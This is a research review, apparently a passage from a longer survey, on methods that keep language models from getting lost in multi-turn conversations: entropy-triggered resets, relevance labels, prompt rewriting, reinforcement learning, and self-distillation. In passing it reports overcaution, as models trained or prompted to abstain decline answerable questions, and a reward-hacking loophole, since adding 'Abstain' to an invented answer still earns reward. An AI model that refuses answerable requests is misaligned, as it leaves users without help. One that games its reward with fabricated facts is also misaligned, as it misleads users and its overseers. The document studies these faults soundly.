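ERGO averages the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over all the tokens in a reply and compares the result with the average for the previous reply. Entropy is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. Using natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each, and 0.33 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the average rises by more than a threshold, the model rewrites the user's messages so far into one prompt. A fresh copy of the model answers that prompt, and the conversation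 continues from there without the old history. The threshold ranges from 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.3 for GPT-4o. The researchers set it for each model on about 80 examples from maths conversations and kept it for all tasks.

On the four usual tasks and table captions, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 44.3 in the sharded condition to 71.8 with ERGO, and GPT-4o's rose from 51.4 to 75.6. With all the pieces in one list, the models scored 73.8 and 79.2. ERGO appears to close more than 85% of the gap between the sharded and single-list scores without any information about which message is last.

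Resets were too rare to explain all of the gains for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o reset once per 51 shards, and a conversation has about six, so at most 12% of its conversations contained a reset. Even if every reset had turned a complete failure into a success, its average score would have risen by 12 points, not the reported 24. For GPT-4o-mini, resets could explain at most 21 of the 27.5 points. Khalid and colleagues took the sharded scores from Laban and colleagues instead of running that condition again, so some of the improvement probably comes from differences between the two experiments. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 reset about once per conversation, which is often enough that resets could account for their gains of about 22 points.

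Comparing triggers gives better evidence, since every version ran in the same set-up. With Llama-3.1-8B and 50 questions per task, resetting after jumps in entropy raised tool-call accuracy by 12.5 points. Resetting after every fifth shard raised it by 8.5 points and resetting at random moments by 4.5, although both used more resets. On database queries, resetting after entropy jumps gained 40 points and resetting after every fifth shard gained 26, but the entropy trigger also caused more resets (96 against 44). Timing seems to matter for tool calls, but the extra resets may explain the difference on database queries.

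Entropy does not reliably detect some hallucinations. Once "five business days" is in the conversation, the model may repeat it with high confidence, which would not trigger a reset. The method also needs token probabilities, and OpenAI's interface gave the researchers only those of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which made the entropy estimates less reliable for short replies.

### Marking turns by relevance

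Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, keep the whole conversation and add labels to it. They argue that models get lost because nothing in a flat transcript distinguishes an important condition from small talk. SeDT gives each user message a relevance score:

relevance = 0.6 · similarity + 0.2 · word overlap + 0.2 · position

The similarity and word-overlap scores compare each message with a fixed goal for the task, such as "Calculate and give the final numerical answer". The position score is highest in the middle of the conversation, where models tend to miss information. Messages with at least average relevance are labelled CONFIRMED, and the others UNCERTAIN. Each message also gets the sum of its own score and all later ones. This comes from the Decision Transformer, a reinforcement learning method that labels each step with the reward still to come. The model receives the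 labelled conversation when it writes its final answer, and sometimes a second call checks that answer.

SeDT raised average scores on tool calls, maths and Python from 53.3 to 68.7 for GPT-4o-mini, from 57.3 to 75.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 63.1 to 73.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. Scores improved for all nine combinations of model and task, and unreliability fell in seven. On the same three tasks, the Mediator brought GPT-4o-mini to an average of 76.8. Setti and colleagues also rate SeDT above Laban and colleagues' recap, which scored 66.5, but the recap's average includes database queries, which Setti and colleagues left out. The recap added 16.1 points to the sharded score in its own experiment, and SeDT added 15.4 to the sharded score in its own.

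It isn't clear that the relevance scores cause the improvement. As a control, the researchers replaced them with random numbers for GPT-4o-mini on 25 maths problems. Accuracy was 60.8% with random scores and 68.0% with real ones, a difference of nine correct runs out of 125. They had also used 25 maths problems with the same model to validate the formula's weights, which may favour the real scores.

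An example in the SeDT paper shows how the labels can go wrong. A user asks what percentage of a dance class takes hip-hop, gives the class size and the shares taking other styles, and ends by saying that the rest take hip-hop. SeDT labels both the question and that last fact UNCERTAIN, although the problem can't be solved without them. None of the five messages is very similar to the generic goal sentence, so position contributes most of every score. An open-ended chat would pose another problem, because it has no fixed goal to compare messages with.

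### What a rewrite can lose or invent

Some messages make sense only next to the reply they refer to. In a real conversation that Huang and colleagues examined, a user asked for citations and then wrote, "The second one is not working." If a request is built only from the user's messages, the model can't tell which citation is faulty. ERGO has this weakness, as does the Mediator when it follows the sample rules. It may often be harmless, since 36.4% of the user turns in Huang and colleagues' data were largely self-contained, but a system has to recognize the turns that depend on earlier replies. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the old replies. It preserved more than 99% of the full-history performance but still used 87% of the tokens.

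A model's good earlier replies can also help it keep using what the user said. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), removing them often made answers worse when the user had mentioned an easily overlooked condition, apparently because the replies had restated it. Models usually did better without their earlier replies when the problem was outdated information.

Deleting a small word can reverse a request. Singh and colleagues warn that shortening a conversation word by word can remove a negation or a correction. The Mediator's sample rules delete "actually", which people often use to correct themselves. If the customer wrote "store credit, actually no, the card", a careless rewrite could keep both options or the wrong one.

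When a user changes his mind, pasting the messages together keeps both the rejected option and the chosen one. Singh and colleagues also note that repeating every earlier message often makes a model answer old requests again. A rewriter that understood the correction could do better. The sharded test can't show this advantage because its user never changes his mind, so a fair comparison between the Mediator and a plain list would need conversations in which users do.

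A rewriter can also add details the user never gave. The Mediator is prompted to write a "clear and complete user request", but after the first message of a sharded conversation most of the facts are still missing. If the Mediator fills a gap with a guess, the guess reaches the assistant as the user's own words. The assistant can't compare it with the original, and a fact checker that treats the user's message as true would accept it. Keeping the original messages beside the rewrite would make such errors detectable, but it would lengthen the context. The published scores count only correct answers, so they don't measure how often a rewrite dropped or invented a condition.

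## Reinforcement learning on whole conversations

A rewriter such as the Mediator changes what the model reads but not its tendency to guess. Reinforcement learning (RL) can target that tendency. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, argue that ordinary RL strengthens it, because a model rewarded only for correct answers can sometimes earn a reward by guessing but never by waiting. Their method, RLAAR, also rewards the model for declining to answer while information is missing.

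RLAAR trains on whole simulated conversations. The model writes every reply, its early replies stay in the context, and it receives a single reward at the end. An early guess can therefore make the model lose its reward four turns later. Most RL for language models instead treats earlier turns as fixed text and trains only the next reply.

### Three kinds of rollout

Li and colleagues cut 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 programming problems into shards, like those in the sharded test. In the simplest kind of rollout, the model gets a whole problem in one message and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a solvable conversation, it gets one shard per turn until the problem is complete, and only its last reply is scored, in the same way. In an unsolvable conversation, the model never gets some of the shards, and its last reply earns 1 if it contains the word "Abstain" and 0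 if it doesn't. Simple software can assign both rewards by comparing a maths answer with the known one, running the model's program against tests, or searching for the word.

By default, one conversation in ten is shortened so that it is unsolvable. Until it ends, it looks to the model just like the first part of a solvable conversation. What the model learns from its last reply there can therefore carry over to the middle of a complete conversation, where its replies receive no direct reward. In real use this behavior would be deferral, but it is labelled "abstention" in the published scores.

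Starting training on long conversations works poorly because GRPO provides no learning signal when all rollouts in a group earn the same reward. RLAAR uses groups of four, so if a model solves five-shard problems 5% of the time, all four rollouts fail in 81% of groups. At a 50% success rate, all four rewards are equal in 12.5% of groups.

RLAAR therefore follows a curriculum. Training begins with whole problems, and the average reward over five steps becomes the baseline. The model then moves to problems split into two shards, and the number of shards rises by one each time its average reward reaches 80% of the baseline. After passing the five-shard level, it trains for up to 100 more steps on problems with a random number of shards from one to five.

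### RLAAR against supervised fine-tuning

Li and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model: the original, one trained with SFT on Gemini 2.5 Pro outputs, and one trained with RLAAR. The table gives accuracy in the concatenated condition, then in the sharded one. The ratio is sharded accuracy as a percentage of concatenated accuracy, averaged over the four tasks. The abstention score is the percentage of unsolvable conversations in which the model indicates that it can't answer yet. GPT-4o judged abstention, and its judgments matched people's on 92 to 97% of a sample of maths replies.

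| Version | Maths | Python | Database queries | Tool calls | Ratio | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4 → 72.8 | 60.0 → 35.0 | 76.0 → 46.1 | 99.0 → 48.5 | 62.6 | 33.5 |
| SFT | 87.4 → 75.6 | 58.4 → 34.2 | 67.6 → 40.2 | 90.2 → 41.6 | 62.7 | 49.0 |
| RLAAR | 87.2 → 82.2 | 63.2 → 44.8 | 77.6 → 63.2 | 97.4 → 52.3 | 75.1 | 73.4 |

SFT lowered average accuracy from 50.6 to 47.9 in the sharded condition and from 80.9 to 75.9 in the concatenated one, losses that the ratio doesn't reflect. With RLAAR, sharded accuracy rose to 60.6 and concatenated accuracy stayed at about 81. The ratio also makes small models look better than they are. RLAAR's ratio of 75.1 is higher than GPT-4.1's 69.4, although GPT-4.1 solves slightly more sharded problems (63.1%).

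The same comparison on Qwen2.5-7B gave ratios of 54.6 for the original, 55.0 for SFT and 76.4 for RLAAR. This is still weak evidence that RL is better than SFT in general, because the SFT models imitated Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same fault, with a ratio of only 56.6 and an abstention score of 35.6. Li and colleagues don't describe how they prompted Gemini or selected its outputs. A fairer test would train the SFT model on conversations that went well.

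RLAAR's largest gain was 17 points on database queries, which it was not trained on. Its smallest was 4 points on tool calls, the task on which the Mediator helped most. The gain on tool calls may be noise, because the sharded test has only about 100 instructions per task, as *Found in Conversation* points out, and Li and colleagues report no margins of error.

In one sample conversation, a user asks how many vines Steve needs to grow his cherry tomatoes, then supplies the facts one by one. An ordinary model assumes ten plants and answers 10, gives new answers as facts arrive, and wrongly ends on 10 again. The RLAAR model lists what is missing and abstains at each turn until it has all the facts, then correctly answers 21.

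### Too much abstention

Li and colleagues varied the share of unsolvable conversations in the training of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Share of unsolvable conversations | Ratio | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0 | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 0.1 | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 0.2 | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 0.3 | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 0.4 | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 92.8 |

Even without any unsolvable conversations, the ratio rose, so training on whole conversations helps by itself. But the model also became more likely to guess, as its abstention score fell from 23.0 to 17.4. With the largest share of unsolvable conversations, the model abstained in nearly all of them and in many solvable ones too. This is predictable from the rewards, because a model that always abstains gets half of the available reward when half of the conversations are unsolvable, but only a tenth when a tenth are.

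Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, also found that ordinary RL makes models answer incomplete questions more confidently. They deleted one or two conditions from maths problems and rewarded the model for asking for clarification, hedging or refusing. On sharded maths, Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.4 before training, 47.2 after ordinary RL and 55.4 with the extra reward. The average improvement they report is 75% over the original models, but only about 21% over ordinary RL. They trained on single prompts, so the results suggest that a model can learn, to some extent, to hold off answering when information is missing without training on conversations.

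The evidence for RLAAR's curriculum is harder to interpret. Training Qwen3-1.7B on random lengths from the start gave a ratio of 63.2, against 71.9 with the curriculum. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 barely changed the ratio, but the model took 470 steps instead of 90 to pass all the levels. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 cut the ratio to 40.9. Li and colleagues suggest that the model then advanced too quickly to learn much. Yet a model that skipped the levels scored far higher, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

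RLAAR's training covered only maths and code, and Li and colleagues leave factual questions to future work. In their unsolvable conversations, the user always has the missing fact. In turn 2 of the refund conversation, the shop's policy doesn't give the processing time and the customer doesn't know it, so waiting for her to supply it would be useless. The abstention reward also depends only on whether the reply contains the word "Abstain", so a model could invent a refund time, add that word and still earn 1. Factual questions need a reward that depends on what the model knows or can look up.

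### Credit assignment over many turns

A single reward at the end of a conversation gives little information about which reply earned it. Researchers call working this out credit assignment. Suppose the refund conversation were a rollout, and a scorer gave it 0 because the refund policy doesn't support the promise in turn 4. Basic GRPO would penalize the correct answer in turn 1 as much as the reply in turn 2, where the error began.

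Averaging over many rollouts corrects some of this, since correct first answers also occur in conversations that end well. But the more replies share a reward, the harder it is to tell from that reward how good any one of them was. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, covers agents that work for 100 turns or more. For these agents, one wrong action at turn 3 can cause dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty.

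Conversations with people add two difficulties. Users with the same goal phrase things and react differently, so a good reply can precede a bad outcome by chance. It's also hard to score a reply in the middle of a conversation, because there is no test for a clarifying question comparable to the ones software can run on a finished program.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, estimate how much each reply contributed. They train a second language model, the scorer, to predict how whole conversations turn out, and compute

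score of reply k = β · Σ log [P_scorer(token) / P_ref(token)]

share of reply k = exp(score k / η) / Σ exp(score j / η)

The first sum runs over the tokens in reply k and the second over all replies in the conversation. P_ref comes from a fixed reference model, β sets the scale of the scores, and η controls how evenly the method divides the credit. Each reply then gets its share of the final reward. With η = 1, two replies that score 1 and 0 would get 73% and 27% of that reward.

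They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and simulated users. The table compares it with giving every reply the same whole-conversation reward.

| Training | Maths tutoring | Document writing | Medical consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Same reward for every reply | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Shared by estimated contribution | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

The crude reward had already produced most of the gain in writing and medical consultation, but almost none in tutoring. Assigning credit more finely didn't always help, since an existing method that assigns it token by token scored only 56.4 on medical consultation.

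To see whether the shares made sense, three experts chose the best and worst replies in 32 conversations. The shares matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. One weakness is that even good replies get 0 in a completely failed conversation, because there is no final reward to divide. *VETTA* (2026) instead trains a small model to estimate the value of whole replies and single tokens, and combines the two estimates in each update.

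RLAAR starts with short conversations to make credit assignment easier, but doesn't try to divide credit among replies. Zheng and colleagues object that such methods give the model no detailed feedback on its middle replies, where errors enter the context. The objection is mostly right, although by shortening conversations RLAAR does score some replies that would otherwise be in the middle.

*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) combines RL with the rewriting approach. The model keeps short notes, rewrites them at every turn and reads them instead of the full history. The reward depends on the final answer, which encourages the model to learn which facts to keep. The method recovered up to 60 points of the multi-turn loss on school maths and did better than RL with the full history. The benefit carried over to harder maths and to questions about long documents.

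### Single-turn answers as anchors

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* avoids much of the credit problem by training only the last reply. Its method, RLSTA, starts from finished conversations and keeps those in which the model does worse than it would with all the facts in a single message. For each one, the model writes eight new last replies, which earn

reward = correctness (0 or 1) + anchor / 8

anchor = [P_ref(token 1 | full instruction) × … × P_ref(token n | full instruction, earlier tokens)]^(1/n)

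The anchor is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model would give each token of the reply if it saw only the full instruction. A reply that relies on an outdated or invented detail from the conversation tends to get a lower anchor.

In one example, a user asks what John's physical therapy cost and reveals the details over several turns. The original model invents a claim that insurance covers 80% of the bill. When the user gives the hourly price, it repeats the claim and answers $600. The trained model, given the same history, ignores the claim and correctly answers $3,000. The invented insurance coverage is the same kind of error as the "five business days" in the refund conversation.

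The anchor isn't very sensitive to one invented detail in a long reply. If 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.9 and an invented figure has 0.01, the anchor is 0.86, compared with 0.90 for a reply without the figure. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so this small difference can still matter when those rewards are otherwise nearly equal. That may help explain why a version with only the anchor as its reward worked about as well as the full method. The anchor-only version could be useful where software can't check answers, although the researchers had used correctness checks to select the conversations. Without that selection, it matched ordinary GRPO on the same data, but both scored lower.

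The researchers trained only on maths and tested two conversation patterns. In one, the user adds facts turn by turn. In the other, the user starts with a complete problem that contains wrong values, then corrects them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Maths, facts added | Python, facts added | Maths, facts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 31.2 | 66.9 |
| SFT | 74.0 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
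| DPO | 63.3 | 31.2 | 52.2 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 80.3 | 33.6 | 83.6 |
| RLSTA | 85.7 | 35.0 | 82.2 |

This is a better comparison of SFT and RL than RLAAR's, because the SFT model learned from correct single-turn answers placed after the multi-turn histories instead of from a teacher that gets lost. RL still did clearly better on maths. Most of the gain came from ordinary GRPO; the anchor raised the score by 5 points on one maths test and lowered it by 1 on the other. The anchor helped more on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, adding 6 points when the user supplied maths facts and 8 on Python.

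The correction test also shows a limit of learning to wait. A customer who miscounts the days since delivery seems to give the chatbot everything it needs, so it has no reason to wait. It has to answer, then revise its answer when she corrects herself.

To justify training only the last reply, the researchers used GPT-4o to look for the cause of failed conversations, and it traced 70 to 90% of the errors to earlier replies. Better last replies alone could probably fix a smaller share. In the earlier experiment, replacing old replies with "Acknowledged" turned about half of the failures into successes.

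On Qwen2.5-7B, the average ratio was 74.4 for RLSTA and 76.4 for RLAAR. RLSTA did better on maths and tool calls, while RLAAR did better on Python and database queries, possibly because RLAAR's training included code. When the system prompt also told the RLSTA model to abstain if necessary, its ratio rose to 77.3. The researchers took RLAAR's results from Li and colleagues instead of rerunning the method, so these small differences don't establish which method is better.

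### Rewarding a reply for what follows

RLAAR rewards the model for saying that it can't answer, but not for finding out what it needs. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply for its effect on later turns. After a candidate reply, the model and a simulated user continue the conversation for up to two more turns. They do this three times, and the reply earns the average of

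task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success might mean a correct answer or similarity to a target document. The middle term penalizes long conversations, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A model judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. A question earns credit if the user's answer leads to a better result. Comparing several replies to the same history is also a form of credit assignment, since it helps separate the effect of one reply from that of everything before it.

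For example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply is a program that also removes common words, which the user didn't want. Another asks which tools and options the user prefers. The program scored higher when judged only on immediate helpfulness, but the question scored higher under the reward based on simulated later turns.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways with these rewards. SFT on the highest-scoring replies was barely better than prompting the original model to be proactive, scoring 35.2 against 35.0 on document writing, 11.7 against 11.0 on code and 13.5 against 12.5 on maths. Further training with PPO, an older RL algorithm, raised writing to 38.5 and code to 14.0. DPO on newly generated replies gave the best maths score, 16.5. The reported average improvement of 18.5% over the best baselines is a relative gain on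 low scores, and on maths it amounts to four percentage points.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* tested CollabLLM on sharded tasks and found no improvement. CollabLLM scored 43.3 on maths, compared with 44.3 for the original model and 65.4 for RLSTA. The user in that test eventually supplies every fact, so asking for them gains little. CollabLLM should help more when users would otherwise leave something out.

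CollabLLM can also ask for clarification when it doesn't need to. On a set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it failed to answer 28% of the clear questions directly, up from 10%. Like RLAAR with too many unsolvable conversations, it became more cautious partly by not directly answering questions it could have answered.

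Unlike the other methods here, CollabLLM has been tested with real users. Wu and colleagues had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an AI assistant. Each person worked for at least eight turns with the original model, the prompted version or CollabLLM, without knowing which. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM. People using it also finished 10.4% faster than with the original model and took 15.6% less time than with the prompted version, which tended to ask unnecessary questions.

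Participants also rated the interaction every three turns. Ratings of the original model fell in the later turns, while ratings of CollabLLM rose. This suggests that the training helped in longer conversations, although eight turns of writing is a limited test. One participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given and knew too little about a recent sporting event. The ratings measured how much people liked the documents and the conversation, so they don't show whether the assistant's factual statements were correct.

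## Self-distillation compared with prompting on the same test

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores, whereas in *Found in Conversation*, Tianlang Chen, Shirley Wu and Jure Leskovec train a model on its own single-turn behaviour. The model given a task's facts in a list is the teacher, and the same model given them turn by turn is the student. They call this self-distillation because distillation normally trains one model to match a different model's probabilities. They also tested four inference-time methods on the same five models and problems.

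### Stage one: learning to wait

The training problems come from GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school maths that also supplied the maths tasks for the sharded test. The researchers left out the 103 test problems and had GPT-4o split each of the others into three to eight shards. They kept only problems that still worked for all five models when the shards were presented as a list, both in the original order and shuffled.

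The first stage is SFT on conversations in which the assistant waits until the last turn to answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the intermediate replies, about 45% of them as questions and the rest as statements. Their wording varies because a model trained on one stock phrase may learn the phrase without learning when to use it. Early replies are general because the question about Jay's snowball fight, for example, doesn't reveal on its own that melting matters. Later replies can ask for a specific fact, and a judge checked that the user supplies it in a later turn.

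For the final replies, the researchers had each model answer the list version of each problem ten times and trained it on its own correct answers, using a different one in each pass through the data. For the few problems a model never solved, they used the benchmark's solution. The SFT models that Li and colleagues compared with RL imitated a teacher that got lost itself, and this method avoids that weakness.

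When Llama-3.1-8B wrote its own deferrals, its accuracy after both stages was 70.1%, compared with 71.7% in the standard version, which used deferrals written by GPT-4o-mini. The gain therefore does not come from GPT-4o-mini's deferrals.

### Stage two: one model as teacher and student

After SFT, the model waits but tends to go on refusing when it has enough information. The second stage works on the final answer:

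1. The student, which is the model after SFT, goes through a sharded conversation and writes its own intermediate replies.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads all the shards as a list and writes an answer.
3. Both compute their next-token probabilities at every position in that answer, the teacher after the list and the student after the conversation.
4. An update to the student's adapter moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

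The loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the n tokens of the answer:

loss = (1/n) · Σ JS(T, S)

JS(T, S) = ½ · KL(T ‖ M) + ½ · KL(S ‖ M), with M = (T + S) / 2

KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(token) · log [P(token) / M(token)]

T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities at one position, and M is their average. The first KL term is large when the teacher gives high probability to tokens that get low probability from the student. The second is large in the reverse case, such as when the student gives high probability to a number left over from an early guess. Dividing by n stops long answers from counting more than short ones.

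In the tomato problem from the RLAAR example, the right answer is 21 and the model's early guess was 10. If, where the answer appears, the teacher gives "21" a probability of 0.9 and "10" a probability of 0.1, while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. The two KL terms are then 0.226 and 0.184, and the divergence is 0.205. The divergence would be 0 if the student and teacher assigned the same probabilities, and it can't exceed 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so one token on which they differ completely can't dominate the rest.

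The student's intermediate replies stay in its context but receive no training signal in this stage, because a teacher that already has every fact would answer when the student should wait.

### Results on maths

The researchers ran ten conversations for each of the 103 test problems. The table gives accuracy before and after both stages of training.

| Model | Concatenated | Sharded | Share of gap closed |
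|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 → 52.6 | 39.2 → 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 → 72.3 | 44.7 → 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 → 82.6 | 58.9 → 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 → 77.8 | 54.4 → 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4 → 88.0 | 61.2 → 82.4 | 75% |

The last column is the recovery rate, the gain in the sharded condition divided by the original gap between the concatenated and sharded conditions. For Qwen2.5-7B it is

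(78.7 − 58.9) / (85.0 − 58.9) = 19.8 / 26.1 = 76%

The paper's headline figure of at least 92% uses a different ratio, which divides sharded accuracy after training by concatenated accuracy before training. For Qwen2.5-7B, that is 78.7 / 85.0 = 93%. This makes the method's effect look larger than it is, because the untrained model already scores 69% on the same ratio.

The low end of the 95% confidence interval for the gain is at least 13.5 points for every model, so the gains are too large to be chance. It is less clear how much single-turn ability the models lost. Llama-3.2-3B lost 7.6 points in the concatenated condition and now does better in conversation than with a list, which the researchers attribute to its small capacity. They consider single-turn ability preserved in the other four models because the intervals before and after training overlap. But three of those four also lost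 a little, and overlapping intervals don't rule out a small real loss.

Besides correcting early guessing, the training makes the models more likely to attempt an answer at all, which accounts for part of the improvement. The original Llama-3.1-8B made no answer attempt in 22.2% of conversations, even after the user had supplied every fact, and training cut this to 3.3%. Since those conversations count as failures, this change could explain up to 19 points of the model's 27-point gain. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 5.0% to 0.9%, which could explain at most 4 points of its 20-point gain.

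Conversations also became shorter for four of the models. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from an average of 1,693 tokens to 1,143, OLMo's shrank by about as much, and Llama-3.1-8B's shrank by 17%. Llama-3.2-3B's stayed the same length. The number of turns hardly changed, so conversations became shorter because the models replaced long speculative solutions with short requests for information.

### Which parts of the training matter

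On Llama-3.1-8B, SFT alone raised sharded accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the second stage raised it to 60.0% when the intermediate replies came from a fixed set, and to 71.7% when the student generated them. Switching to the student's own replies gave the largest gain of the three steps. This may be because the student has to answer after its own replies in actual use, and fixed replies don't contain its particular mistakes.

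These results don't show whether the second stage needs the first. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a similar method but no SFT stage, and its sharded maths accuracy rose from 66.0% to 82.5%. In their version, the student also writes the final answer that both copies score. The loss is KL(S ‖ T), which mainly penalizes the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. Using KL(T ‖ S) instead gave 79.0%. SFT on the same conversations left accuracy at 66.0%, and GRPO raised it to 74.8%.

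A bigger teacher does not help. In *Found in Conversation*, ordinary distillation from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-3B lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 39.2% to 30.7%. The researchers argue that stronger models make poor teachers here because they also get lost in conversation. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues let a 14B teacher read the complete instruction, and Qwen3-8B still reached only 69.9%. They suggest that a mismatch between models may be part of the problem, and a student has little to gain from copying another model's phrasing.

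Lin and colleagues also tested directly whether training makes a model less dependent on its own mistakes. They gave the original and trained models a complete maths problem, followed by an assistant message that presented a wrong answer as already checked. The original model's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 33.0%, while the trained model's fell only to 89.3%. The test resembles turn 4 of the refund conversation, except that a maths model can ignore the wrong answer and work out the right one from the problem, whereas the refund policy doesn't state a processing time.

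### Database queries and tool calls

To move from maths to other tasks, the researchers gave each trained model a short extra round of SFT on final answers only. This round used 96 to 201 examples for database queries and 45 to 67 for tool calls, and took 0.7 to 6 hours on an A100 GPU. The concatenated scores here come from the original models.

| Model | Database, concatenated | Database, sharded | Tool calls, concatenated | Tool calls, sharded |
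|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.2 | 25.3 → 51.1 | 84.1 | 37.8 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.4 | 31.4 → 62.0 | 89.6 | 45.0 → 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.4 | 39.7 → 70.9 | 95.2 | 42.4 → 85.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 49.9 | 31.5 → 58.3 | 62.0 | 27.9 → 65.5 |
| Phi-4 | 85.0 | 38.5 → 82.2 | 67.3 | 29.9 → 89.0 |

The researchers take this as evidence that the models learned a general way of handling incomplete requests, but some of the gain comes from better formatting. The checker rejects badly formatted tool calls, and Phi-4 learned the format in the extra round, so it now makes correct calls more often in conversation than it originally did from a list. Separating the two effects would require giving the original models the same extra round.

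The evidence from Lin and colleagues is cleaner because their model had no training on the new tasks. After self-distillation on maths conversations alone, Qwen3-8B rose from 58.1% to 83.8% on tool calls, from 54.2% to 70.1% on database queries and from 33% to 49% on Python. SFT on the same conversations reached 84.8% on tool calls and 68.2% on database queries. Training on maths conversations therefore helps with these two tasks, but self-distillation adds little beyond SFT.

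### Deferral prompts and gates

The four inference-time methods in *Found in Conversation* all try to stop the model from answering too soon:

- The deferral rule is a system prompt that forbids the model to assume missing values and tells it to list what it still needs. It must answer as soon as it has enough.
- The readiness check makes the model begin every reply with "READY: YES" or "READY: NO". Only replies marked YES count as answers.
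- The external gate asks GPT-4o-mini at every turn whether the conversation contains enough information, and lets the model attempt an answer only if the judge agrees.
- The self-gate works the same way, with the model as its own judge.

The table compares their sharded maths accuracy with that of the trained models. The last column shows the original models' score when given the shards as a list.

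| Model | No method | Deferral rule | Readiness check | External gate | Self-gate | Training | Concatenated, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.2 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 28.5 | 30.7 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 31.3 | 39.9 | 36.8 | 4.4 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 | 54.1 | 51.6 | 45.6 | 37.7 | 78.7 | 85.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 54.4 | 61.3 | 56.1 | 37.9 | 30.0 | 77.1 | 82.2 |
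| Phi-4 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 68.2 | 42.5 | 63.0 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Only five of the 20 combinations did better than no intervention, all with the two largest models. The best combinations, OLMo with the rule and Phi-4 with the readiness check, closed about a quarter of the gap. The external gate lowered every score by 8 to 19 points.

The high rate of missing final answers helps explain this. Llama-3.1-8B already failed to answer in more than a fifth of conversations, which was its worse fault, and an instruction to be more careful may have made it fail to answer more often. With the self-gate it scored 4.4%, presumably because it almost never classified the information as complete. A gate that always blocked the answer would score 0. The scoring also puts cautious models at a disadvantage because it doesn't directly penalize a wrong early guess.

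Lin and colleagues tested two prompts on Qwen3-8B, which had an accuracy of 66.0% without them. A prompt to check for missing conditions before answering raised accuracy to 67.0%, and a prompt to restate the current goal before every reply raised it to 72.8%. Both scores were well below the 82.5% from training, and adding either prompt to the trained model lowered its score.

### The missing comparison with rewriting

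The researchers conclude that inference-time methods alone are insufficient. Their experiment supports this only for methods that don't change what the model reads about the task. All four methods they tested leave the messages in separate turns, with the model's old replies between them. They didn't test the inference-time method closest to the concatenated condition, which is to rewrite the conversation into one request, as the Mediator does in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*.

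The last column of the table suggests how well a model might do if software pasted the user's messages into a fresh prompt before every reply, since at the last turn the model would read roughly the concatenated version. With concatenated prompts, the untrained Llama models score the same as their trained versions do in conversation, and the other three untrained models score 5 to 7 points higher than theirs. This estimate is optimistic because the simulated user adapts its wording to the assistant's replies, and some messages may be harder to understand without them.

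Khalid and colleagues tested two of the same models with ERGO, which rewrites the user's messages when the model's uncertainty rises sharply. On sharded maths, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.7% and Phi-4 scored 85.3% with ERGO, compared with 71.7% and 82.4% for the trained versions in *Found in Conversation*. These results show that an inference-time method can score in the same range as training, but they don't show which is better, because ERGO's figures come from three runs on 100 problems and its untrained baselines were 7 to 9 points lower than those in *Found in Conversation*.

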